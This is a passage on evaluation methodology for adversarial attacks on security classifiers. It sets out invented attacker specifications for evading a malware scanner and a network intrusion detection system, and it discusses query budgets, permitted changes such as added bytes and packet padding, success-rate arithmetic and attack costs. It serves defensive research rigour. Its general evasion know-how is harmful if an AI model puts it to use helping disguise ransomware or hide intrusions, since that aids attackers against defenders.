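Li and colleagues' description of the MalGuise attacker is a good starting point because it gives the attacker's knowledge, access and permitted changes, but it leaves out how many queries the attacker may send and what the attack may cost. The statements below add both, and all their details are invented.

| | Malware scanner | NIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A static scanner on a Windows laptop, fully updated, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | A flow-based system run by the organisation itself, which alerts analysts but blocks nothing, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% |
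| Goal | Get a working ransomware program past the scan | Reach three more machines from an infected laptop within 24 hours without an alert |
| Knowledge | The types of feature, but not the parameters or training data | That the system uses connection length, packet counts and byte counts, but not its other features, model or training data |
| Queries | Verdicts from the attacker's own disconnected copy, with results after 1, 20 and 1,000 scans per file | None |
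| Permitted changes | Added bytes, sections and imports, and replacement of instructions with equivalent ones | Delays, padding and splitting of the laptop's own packets, but no control over other machines' replies |
| Proof that the attack works | The altered program does the same damage in a sandbox as the original | The laptop reaches all three machines on a test network |
| Costs to report | Price of the scanner, hours of skilled work, computing time | Hours of skilled work, extra traffic, added time |

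The query limits differ because the attacker can see the scanner's verdict but not the NIDS's alerts. If the NIDS blocks traffic automatically, the study should add a second test with a few dozen queries. The study should also repeat each test with an attacker who knows the model's parameters but can make only the same changes. The difference between the two results would measure how much the defender gains by keeping the model secret.

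Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models for tabular data and list eight things to consider in such studies. These include whether an attack transfers, whether its changes are feasible and plausible, whether the target had a defence, and whether the data suit the question. A security study should also report the false-alarm rate and the dates of its training and test data.

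They also warn that an attack's success rate and a model's accuracy under attack add up to 100% only if the attack starts from inputs that the model classified correctly. Suppose a scanner detects 900 of 1,000 malicious files. After 1,000 scans per file, the attacker has evasive versions of 400 of those 900, but only 320 still work. The success rate should be

320 / 900 = 35.6%

A careless study might count the 100 files the scanner had already missed and the 80 that no longer work, and report that 50% evaded detection.

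The attacker's cost per program depends on how many programs they need to disguise. If the scanner costs $40, writing the attack takes 60 hours at $50 an hour, and computing costs $60, the attacker spends $3,100. That is a lot to spend on disguising one program, but spread over 320 programs it is less than $10 each.

Evading the NIDS may hinder the attacker mainly by slowing the attack. If an attacker normally reaches the three machines in 20 minutes but needs 9 hours to do so without raising an alert, the defenders have 27 times as long to notice the intruder some other way. A study that reported only the evasion rate would count this as a complete failure of the NIDS.
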